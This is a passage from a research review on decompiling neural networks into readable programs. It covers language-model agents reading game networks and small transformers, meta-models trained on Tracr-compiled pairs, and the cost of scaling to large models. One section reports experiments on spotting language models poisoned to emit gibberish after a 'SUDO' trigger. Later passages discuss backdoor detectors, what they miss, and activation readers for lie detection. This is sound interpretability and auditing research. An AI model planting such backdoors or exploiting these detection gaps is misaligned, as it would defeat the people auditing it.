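The weights of a cell that is never occupied during training receive no gradient, so they keep their small initial values. A plot of weight sizes therefore shows where each kind of object appeared during training. The plot for the player's own piece has a bright row at the bottom for Breakout, a column for Pong and the corridors of a maze for Pac-Man, and a person can name these games from the plots.

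To test whether Astra could find more than the layout, the researchers trained networks on three further games and asked Astra about each one three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a spaceship that patrols the bottom row and fires upwards | A moving target on the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards; all three answers named the game Frogger |
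| Whac-A-Mole, where doing nothing whacks the mole | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | That doing nothing whacks; Astra described the player as stepping on moles |
| A shooter confined to the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | The layout, and in one run that "up" and "down" fire at targets | The firing, in the other two runs; that missed shots wrap around the screen, in all three |

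Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading a game network is mostly reading its input layer. It may be unfair to hold some of the omissions against Astra, because the networks contain a way of playing, which need not include every rule of the game. If a network avoids hazards regardless of where they come from, no reader could learn from its weights that a spaceship fires them. The Whac-A-Mole error is more serious for decompiling. Astra noticed that the "do nothing" action had the lowest bias and concluded that the network avoids it. But the network must somehow choose that action when a mole is within reach, and that choice is part of the program a decompiler should recover.

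Kundu removed the picture-like input altogether. His networks played Atari games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, so there was no board to plot. Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It found the bytes with the largest weights from the network itself, but identified them from memory maps it remembered. For instance, it matched byte 99 to the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout. On Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but remembered no map that fitted them, and it was wrong all five times.

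Reordering the hidden units made little difference, with 6 of 8 attempts right. This is because the combined size of the weights leading out of a byte is the same in any order. Such reordering is a serious problem for a meta-model that learned Tracr's fixed order.

Opus 5.5 often guessed a network's task from its shape alone. Kundu trained four networks on simple control tasks and padded them all to 8 inputs and 4 outputs. He had overlooked that LunarLander, one of the four tasks, has these dimensions without padding, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When he padded the networks differently, Opus 5.5 was right in all 7 answers that mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 that did not.

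In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) renumbered a network's outputs to test whether a language model was reading the weights or recalling the standard class order. The network sorts photos into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, where outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are normally vehicles and the others are animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5, working without tools, correctly grouped these four outputs but named every output by the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. The test ran only once, but it shows how a decompiled program could have the right structure and the wrong variable names.

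#### Copying heads in small transformers

The most program-like result on trained weights comes from transformers. Kundu trained three character-level language models, one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English, then removed the embedding and output layers so that no remaining weight was tied to a particular character. Opus 5.5 had to find the induction heads, which copy earlier text. It could do calculations on the remaining weights in Python but could not run any part of the models.

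In all 15 runs, Opus 5.5 multiplied each head's query and key matrices together, and its value and output matrices together, then checked which early heads feed which later ones. This is an established technique in human interpretability research, and the prompt did not mention it. Kundu had determined the right answer by running the complete models on repeated random text and measuring how much each head behaved like an induction head. Opus 5.5 named the strongest induction head in all 15 runs. For the Japanese model, it named only that head each time. For the other two models, it usually also named some heads with low scores.

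A heatmap of the input layer cannot explain this result, because Kundu had removed that layer. But an induction head is a well-known mechanism, and Opus 5.5 was told to look for it. In the Python model, it also missed a head that attends to the previous character, because it had concluded that such heads occur only in the first layer. When asked which language each model had learned, it answered "English" 15 times out of 15.

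Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. The Breakout network, with 815 non-zero weights, is between those two sizes, and its decompilers could also use Python.

### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues proposed, but did not test, that language models could one day audit a network for hidden problems without running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this idea by training small language models with 190 million parameters and poisoning some of them to produce gibberish whenever the word "SUDO" appears in angle brackets. Astra was given the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to say which was poisoned without running any code.

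| Comparison | Astra's correct answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poison added by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious or harmless adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) | 23 of 32 | 1% |

The last column treats each run as a separate test, but the runs reused a few models. Ten correct answers about one poisoned model show that Astra was consistent, but they are little evidence of how it would do on a different one.

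Astra never found the trigger or described what the poisoned models do. In the first comparison, it always mistook a few rare tokens for the trigger. Their embeddings had changed in the poisoned model and looked untrained in the clean one. These tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the entire vocabulary. In the second comparison, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop writing early. Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of adapters in which one had a backdoor. It picked the right one in 30 of 64 attempts, about what guessing would give.

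Reading so many weights as text is slow. Kundu measured between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens per weight for Claude, depending on the format. At the lower rate, 190 million weights would take about 500 million tokens, so Astra can only have looked at a small part of each model.

In Kundu's study, Opus 5.5 picked the flattering language model from the weights in all 6 attempts. Astra had failed all 4 attempts at this question, the hardest reading question in the MIT post. But Kundu also gave Opus 5.5 the vocabulary and the embedding table, which the pairs had in common, and the two studies used different models, so the results can't be used to compare Astra with Opus 5.5.

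### The dispute over "native" reading

Critics objected to the post within days, and Goworek and colleagues summarize their main points. Matthew Honnibal argued that "natively reading weights" covers very different set-ups. Only three of the experiments worked from raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and the one that repaired a language model also ran that model. Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code produce the first-layer heatmap, and denied that language models are superhuman at this. Andreas Maier described the written networks as hand-designed programs compiled into weights.

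The post also reports that Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Curtis Pyke objected that the edit only stops the model from repeating itself until it runs out of space, without improving its mathematics. Kundu found that increasing only the randomness of the model's output raised the score from 6.7% to about 21%, roughly a third of the gain from Opus 5.5's full edit. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the repairer understood the network.

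In the post's defence, Kundu says that Takehi and colleagues described their results as early and released complete logs. The tests with shuffled weights and altered games are also evidence against the suspicion that Astra was guessing or remembering. Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run on his laptop, can also interpret weights. Goworek and colleagues found it much less reliable. It identified the right game in 50 of 132 attempts, though this was still well above its 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

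The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the work "cool". He thinks it shows Astra doing old-fashioned mechanistic interpretability surprisingly well, rather than anything spooky. Goworek and her coauthors largely agree. They argue that an agent can be useful without being superhuman, because interpretability methods produce far more material than people can inspect, and much of the inspection is repetitive.

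Researchers also disagree about whether the ability arose without training for it. Goworek and colleagues suspect that it is a side effect of training on other tasks, such as coding, but allow that the labs may have trained on something similar. Fazl Barez of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it probably emerged only because the model had learned from earlier experiments by people. OpenAI's training data would settle the question but is not public.

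The argument about the word "natively" matters little for decompiling, because a decompiler may use Python, or even run the network, as long as someone can check the program it returns. The heatmap matters more, since it accounts for most of the success at naming games, though not for the Breakout programs or the copying heads.

### Compared with a purpose-trained meta-model

| | Thurnherr and Riesen's meta-model | A general language model |
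|---|---|---|
| Training data for the task | About 533,000 compiled pairs | None that is publicly known |
| Size | About 30 million parameters | Undisclosed, but vastly larger |
| Networks it accepts | Transformers compiled by Tracr, with small matrices | Any network that fits into text |
| Output | RASP, from a fixed list of functions | Python or plain English |
| Work per network | One short run | Several minutes and thousands of tokens |
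| Evidence | 1,000 test programs, 73% functionally equivalent | Four written networks, all matched in every tested state; no trained network |

The general model is far more flexible. It can write functions that no fixed list contains, and the agents decompiled a kind of network for which nobody had built training pairs. It can also match units to the variables they hold, which neither learned decompiler does.

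The meta-model is easier to evaluate than the general models. It takes little enough compute to run on thousands of held-out programs, and anyone who has its weights can repeat the test. Astra and Opus 5.5 are commercial services that can change without notice, and the MIT post's networks and logs are now public, so later models may have trained on them. The general models can also be confidently wrong. Ahmed showed Opus 5.5 a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, and it described the network as a classifier of animal photos, with 70% confidence. Errors in a program are easier to catch than errors in a description, because anyone can run the program and compare its outputs with the network's.

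Ahmed describes an intermediate option, Weight Oracles, which are language models trained further to read raw weights, with ordinary code handling the steps that involve no weights. They predict what small transformers compute with up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases, but this is simulation, and a program would still have to be extracted. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests models without such training on 42 tasks in reading, repairing and writing weights. It finds that the best agents can read small networks but cannot yet repair language models.

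Nobody appears to have given a general language model the test that the learned decompilers took. A researcher could easily generate 1,000 new RASP programs, compile them with Tracr, ask the model to recover each program from its weights, and check the answers by compiling them. The programs would need to be new because the model may remember the ones in Tracr's library or in TracrBench. If each program took as much output as Opus 5.5 used on Breakout, the output alone would cost about $740 at the prices Kundu paid. A general model would probably do well, since compiled weights are as sparse and regular as the Breakout network's.

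Trained weights would be a harder and more useful test. The Breakout networks trained by PPO have the same shape as Astra's and play the same game, so a researcher could ask a language model to decompile one into a Python program and count the states in which the program and the network choose the same move.

Written networks could also supply training pairs for meta-models, since a language model can describe every unit as it writes. Goworek and colleagues suggest using them as test cases for interpretability methods. But their weights are sparse and look compiled, and Tracr already provides such weights with far less compute. Training written networks further to make them look more natural does not seem to work. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, a single standard PPO update destroyed most of a written network's ability to play.

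## What decompiling a large language model would require

Every network that researchers have turned into a program so far has been small, and nearly all performed a single task. In *Decompiling Transformers*, a summary of their D-RASP work, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues claim success only for small models and simple tasks. A large language model has billions of weights and thousands of uses. A meta-model for it would still have to take in the weights, learn from labelled pairs and write a program in some language, and someone would have to check the result.

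The arithmetic below uses a model with 7 billion weights and typical proportions: 32 layers, 4,096 directions in the residual stream and 32 attention heads per layer.

### Fitting the weights into the meta-model

A model with 7 billion weights would be 13.7 million tokens long at Baker's 512 weights per token. If every token attends to every other, each attention head of the meta-model must compute about 190 trillion scores in each layer. The largest networks Thurnherr and Riesen used were 42 tokens long, which requires 1,764 scores per head in each layer.

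Their layout, which uses one token per matrix, fails sooner. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, over 8,000 times as many as fit in their 2,000-wide input. Widening the input does not help much, because a layer that maps 16.8 million numbers to the meta-model's 512-wide internal vectors would need 8.6 billion weights, more than the whole base model.

*Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights*, a set of rough notes, works through the same problem for Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights and a context window of 131,072 tokens. At one weight per token, 0.0016% of a model that size would fit in the window. At 4,096 weights per token, the width of Llama's residual stream, 6.7% would fit.

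The notes also give a reason to doubt that such dense tokens would work. Llama chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a text token carries about 17 bits of information, while the vector that holds it has 4,096 numbers. The model can use the spare capacity to store intermediate results. A token that holds 4,096 weights at 4 bits each carries 16,384 bits, which leaves little capacity for anything else. Attention would also have to process the whole token even when only a few of its weights mattered.

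The notes suggest training a function that spreads each block of weights over several tokens. Because the layers of a large model all have the same parts, Han and colleagues suggest learning shared templates and marking each part with its position. One could also read the weights in two stages. If a first network condenses every 4,096 tokens into 16, the 13.7 million tokens become about 53,000, which today's transformers can handle. But each group of 4,096 tokens holds 2.1 million weights, exactly as many as one attention head of this model, and the first network has to summarise them without information about what the rest of the model does.

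Storing the weights at lower precision would also shrink the input. Han and colleagues argue that large models contain a lot of redundancy, so most of what compression removes should not matter. But compression could remove a backdoor that rarely affects the output.

### Whether the decompiler must be larger than the model

Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler had about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it could read. They say the method will remain impossible to apply to modern models unless this ratio falls significantly. At the same ratio, a model with 7 billion weights would need a decompiler with 7 trillion, which would take up 14 terabytes at two bytes each.

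There is little evidence that the ratio has to hold. Thurnherr and Riesen picked the most accurate settings and did not look for the smallest decompiler that works. Baker found that a meta-model with 10 million weights did about as well on compressed weights as one with 125 million, although both lacked training data. A decompiler also needs some weights to learn the output language and what an attention head looks like, and that number does not grow with the base model. A hand-written inverse of Tracr is the extreme case, since one short script can handle compiled models of any size.

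The script works because Tracr builds everything from a small library, but nobody has a catalogue of the parts in a language model. If larger models contain more kinds of parts, the decompiler has to grow with them. Even Bau Lab's meta-model for recurrent networks, which only had to tell two patterns apart, was 600 times the size of its base models. Researchers could settle some of this by compiling networks of several sizes, training decompilers of several sizes on each, and recording the smallest decompiler that reaches a given accuracy. No such experiment appears to have been published.

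### The price of labelled pairs

No large model comes with a matching program, so the model-program pairs used for training have to be synthetic. The more closely the method of producing these pairs resembles ordinary training, the more resources it takes. The table scales up the reported resource use to a million pairs.

| Kind of network | Reported cost of one | Cost of a million |
|---|---|---|
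| Compiled by Tracr | 0.2 seconds on a processor | 56 processor hours |
| Compressed | 8 to 10 minutes on a processor | 133,000 to 167,000 processor hours |
| Distilled | 4.2 or 10 minutes on a processor | 70,000 or 167,000 processor hours |
| Strictly trained, as in InterpBench | 1 to 8 hours on a graphics card | 1 to 8 million graphics-card hours |

The distilled row has two figures because Baker's thesis gives conflicting times. Either way, the set is feasible to produce, since a thousand processors would finish it in three to seven days. It would give a meta-model about as many distilled examples as there were compiled examples in Baker's work.

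But these million networks are tiny. Suppose that Baker's had about 30,000 weights each, as Thurnherr and Riesen's did, and that the processor time for training grows in proportion to the number of weights. Distilling one network with 7 billion weights would then take about 16,000 processor hours at the lower rate, and distilling a million would take 16 billion. These estimates are probably too low, because larger networks usually also need more training steps. Storing the million networks would take 14 petabytes.

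Besides size, another obstacle is that the training programs are too simple. The program generators write at most 15 lines, which would leave nearly all of a 7-billion-weight network unused. Realistic training pairs would need programs as complex as whatever a language model runs, and if anyone could write those, there would be less need for a decompiler.

Existing collections of trained networks don't fill the gap, because they record how each network was trained and on what data but don't include programs. Han and colleagues list one with more than 1.7 million small image networks, but the transformer collection they describe has 10 image models and 240 fine-tuned versions of them. *Tracr-Injection* suggests a compromise, distilling a known algorithm into a language model that has already been trained. The weights are then realistic, but the label covers only the injected algorithm.

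### A language that can express what the model does

Lindner and colleagues list expressivity, efficiency and realism as limitations of RASP and Tracr, and they expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr. Llama's vocabulary would be too large, because Tracr gives every value its own direction. The current token alone would take 128,000 directions, 31 times the width of Llama's residual stream. A lookup table for pairs of tokens would have 16 billion entries. RASP's selectors either include a position or leave it out, whereas a language model gives each position a weight and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

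D-RASP removes the last two limits, because its selectors hold real-valued scores and its programs output a probability for each token. But Huang and colleagues assume that the model adds a separate vector to the input for each position, as GPT-2 does. Most current language models encode positions in other ways.

Program length is the larger problem. The exact program for four layers of four heads had 16 million lines. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need about 6 × 10³² lines, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would need around 10¹¹⁵. Nobody could write out such a program, so decompiling a large model would depend on how much of it pruning can remove.

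By a rough estimate, the pruned version might need at least 14 million lines. Each line in Thurnherr and Riesen's format has four tokens with 32 options each, so it can carry at most 20 bits. Seven billion weights at 4 bits each hold 28 billion bits. The estimate assumes that 1% of those bits matter to what the model does, but that figure is a guess, and 0.1% or 10% would be just as plausible.

Thurnherr and Riesen admit that their output should not be called human-readable, because a person can need a few minutes to work out what 5 to 12 lines of RASP do. At two minutes for every ten lines, one person would need about 23 working years to understand 14 million lines, assuming that long programs are no harder to follow than short ones.

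#### Whether a short program exists

There may be no short program for much of what a language model does. No rule gives the birthplaces of a hundred thousand people, so a program that reproduces them needs an entry for each one. The same is true of irregular verbs and idioms. Other behaviour, such as choosing the word that sounds most natural, may come from adding up thousands of weak cues. The networks for which D-RASP extraction failed may be small examples of this.

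The reply is that a long program can still be useful. Software also separates code from data, so a line such as `answer = birthplace[person]` stays one line however many people the table contains, and a reader can check one entry without looking at the rest. Programmers maintain systems with millions of lines that no one person has read, because they can search for the part they need. Similarly, someone who wants to know how a model handles requests for medical advice would not need to read what it knows about verbs. Baker also argues that a program describes exactly what a transformer does, in a format people already know how to interpret.

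Decompilation works well for facts, provided that the network stores them separately enough for a decompiler to list them in a table. It helps less with behaviour that depends on many weak cues. A sum of 5,000 small terms is a valid program, but reading it explains very little, because no single term makes much difference and a person cannot keep them all in mind. The value of a full decompilation therefore depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from tables and how much from sums like this, and no published measurement seems to settle that.

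### Checking a program without a source to compare

A real language model's weights were not compiled from a source program, so a researcher can only check the recovered program against the model itself.

Huang and colleagues' threshold of 90% match accuracy is strict, because one wrong position makes the whole input count as a mismatch. To reach 90% on passages of 100 tokens, the program would have to pick the model's most likely next token about 99.9% of the time, if disagreements were independent. A large language model often has several good next tokens, so a program could fail this test through harmless disagreements between tokens with nearly equal probability. Comparing the probabilities that the program and the model give to each token would be fairer.

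A program that matches a model's outputs may still compute them by different steps. For the exact D-RASP program, Huang and colleagues prove that the residual stream at every layer is a linear combination of the program's variables. A researcher could therefore test a shortened program by measuring how much of the residual stream its remaining variables can reconstruct at each layer. Swapping internal values between two runs of the model tests the steps more directly, but it requires knowing where the model stores each variable, which a learned decompiler doesn't provide. Thurnherr and Riesen propose looking at which weight matrix the decompiler attends to most while it writes each line. If those matrices turned out to be the right ones, the researcher would know where to make the swap.

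Two more checks need no source program. A researcher can reorder the model's neurons without changing its function, decompile it again and see whether the program stays the same. They can also add a known behavior, for instance by fine-tuning the model to follow a new rule, and see whether the new program contains it. The second check gives a known answer for only one small part of the model, so it provides little evidence about the rest.

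### Four smaller problems

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the task smaller. The input sizes in the table are for the 7-billion-weight model, with 512 weights per token.

| What the meta-model describes | Input in tokens | Source of labels | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 4,096 | None for heads in trained models | Not with a trained decompiler |
| One property, such as a backdoor | 13.7 million | Researchers plant the property | Yes, on small image classifiers |
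| A change to the weights | About 33,000 | The data used for the change | Yes, in early forms |
| A network taught a flow chart | 13.7 million | The flow chart | No |

Thurnherr and Riesen suggest analysing a transformer one component at a time. A head would fit easily in the meta-model's input. An MLP with hidden layers four times as wide as the residual stream would take about 262,000 tokens, which is harder but may be possible. However, a head's weights refer to directions whose meaning depends on the other components. A head might copy whatever it finds in some direction, and without information about what earlier layers write there, the meta-model can't determine whether that is a name or a punctuation mark. It would also need the embedding matrix and, for later layers, some description of the earlier ones. Opus 5.5 found copying heads, which shows that parts of this are possible, but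 it was looking for a known kind of head.

Thurnherr and Riesen also propose having the decompiler detect only backdoors or deceptive tendencies. This makes the output much simpler and the labels much easier to produce, because a researcher can plant a backdoor in half of the networks and doesn't need a program for any of them. The input is still as large as before. Langosco and colleagues' backdoor detector for image classifiers was more than 99% accurate on familiar kinds of trigger, but Astra's results on poisoned language models were mixed.

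A backdoor detector with 99% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, a detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of model would flag about 10 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a decompiled program could show which alarms are real. A detector also finds only the property it was trained to find.

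**A change to the weights.** Companies often adapt a finished model with a LoRA, which changes a large matrix by the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a LoRA of rank 16, the thin matrices have 4,096 × 16 entries each, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 of the full matrix. Adapting four such matrices in each of the 32 layers takes 16.8 million weights, as many as one full matrix has. These weights fit in about 33,000 tokens, well within Llama's limit.

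Labels are also easier to get, since the researcher knows what data produced the change. Han and colleagues describe a collection of 60,000 LoRAs for image generators, each fitted to a single picture of a celebrity, which can serve as its label. They see LoRAs as a promising common format for methods that work on weights. *Quick thoughts* mentions "loracles", models that read LoRAs, as a related idea that someone has already built. Goworek and colleagues' tests with adapters were harder because Astra had not been trained for the task, and Astra could not identify the adapters with a backdoor.

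This is probably the most practical of the four, because people want to know what a particular fine-tuning run did. It does not explain the base model, however, and the change can depend on that model. If a LoRA strengthens a behaviour that the base model already had, for example, a description of the change alone might make little sense.

*Quick thoughts* proposes generating flow charts, training a model to answer according to each one, and training a reader model to recover each chart from the weights. A chart might tell a model to ask for an order number when a message mentions a refund and to answer in French when the message is in French. These networks would be more natural than distilled ones, because no teacher determines what each block computes. But a chart describes only what the model does. Two models could follow the same chart by different methods, and the reader model would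 learn to give both the same label.

A weight reader trained only on models that were taught a flow chart may also write a plausible chart for an ordinary model, which was never taught one. The notes call the training plan the weakest part of the idea and suggest an alternative that uses linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, the values the model computes while it runs. The weight reader could be trained to predict the outputs of such probes without running the model. It would also learn the probes' mistakes, but the hope is that it would gain a more general understanding.

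### Meta-models that read activations

Reading activations instead of weights removes several of these difficulties. The residual stream at each layer and position is a single vector, which fits into one token of a language model of the same width. *Quick thoughts* describes activation oracles, language models fine-tuned to answer questions about such vectors, such as which secret word the model has been told not to reveal. Activations from one model also share a structure that an oracle can learn once, whereas different models probably represent the same concepts in very different ways. Labels are easy to produce because the researcher writes the prompt that produces the activations and knows what they should contain.

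The reader also doesn't have to be larger than the model it reads. Costarelli and colleagues used phi-2, which has about 2.7 billion weights, to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted Llama into a known state, such as writing negative film reviews, and recorded activations from several of its layers. Then they gave phi-2 a yes-or-no question containing placeholder tokens and replaced the placeholders with the recorded vectors just after phi-2's embedding layer. They trained phi-2 on combinations of four topics (sentiment, emotions, the language of a text, and sentiment in several languages) and tested it on a fifth, whether Llama was lying on 380 questions to which its prompt had supplied the right answers.

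Phi-2 trained on sentiment alone was about 75% accurate at detecting lies, the second-best result. Adding emotions and language identification to the sentiment data lowered accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. Each figure is the average of two runs. The results depend so much on the training data that someone without a test set for lies would not know which version to trust, although Costarelli and colleagues conclude that the method generalises well. They also compare the scores with an untrained phi-2's score of about 20%, which is a poor baseline on balanced yes-or-no questions and probably means that the untrained model often gave neither answer.

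Other groups are training models to read activations or weights directly. Kundu cites 2026 papers on this by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and by Kabra and colleagues.

An activation reader can only describe what happens on the inputs that someone runs, so it can miss a rare trigger. *Quick thoughts* gives this as the main reason to attempt the harder task of reading weights. An activation reader also answers in sentences, which can't be run and compared with the model the way a program can. These limits may be acceptable for a question about one conversation, such as whether the model is lying now. Activation readers also already work on models with billions of weights.
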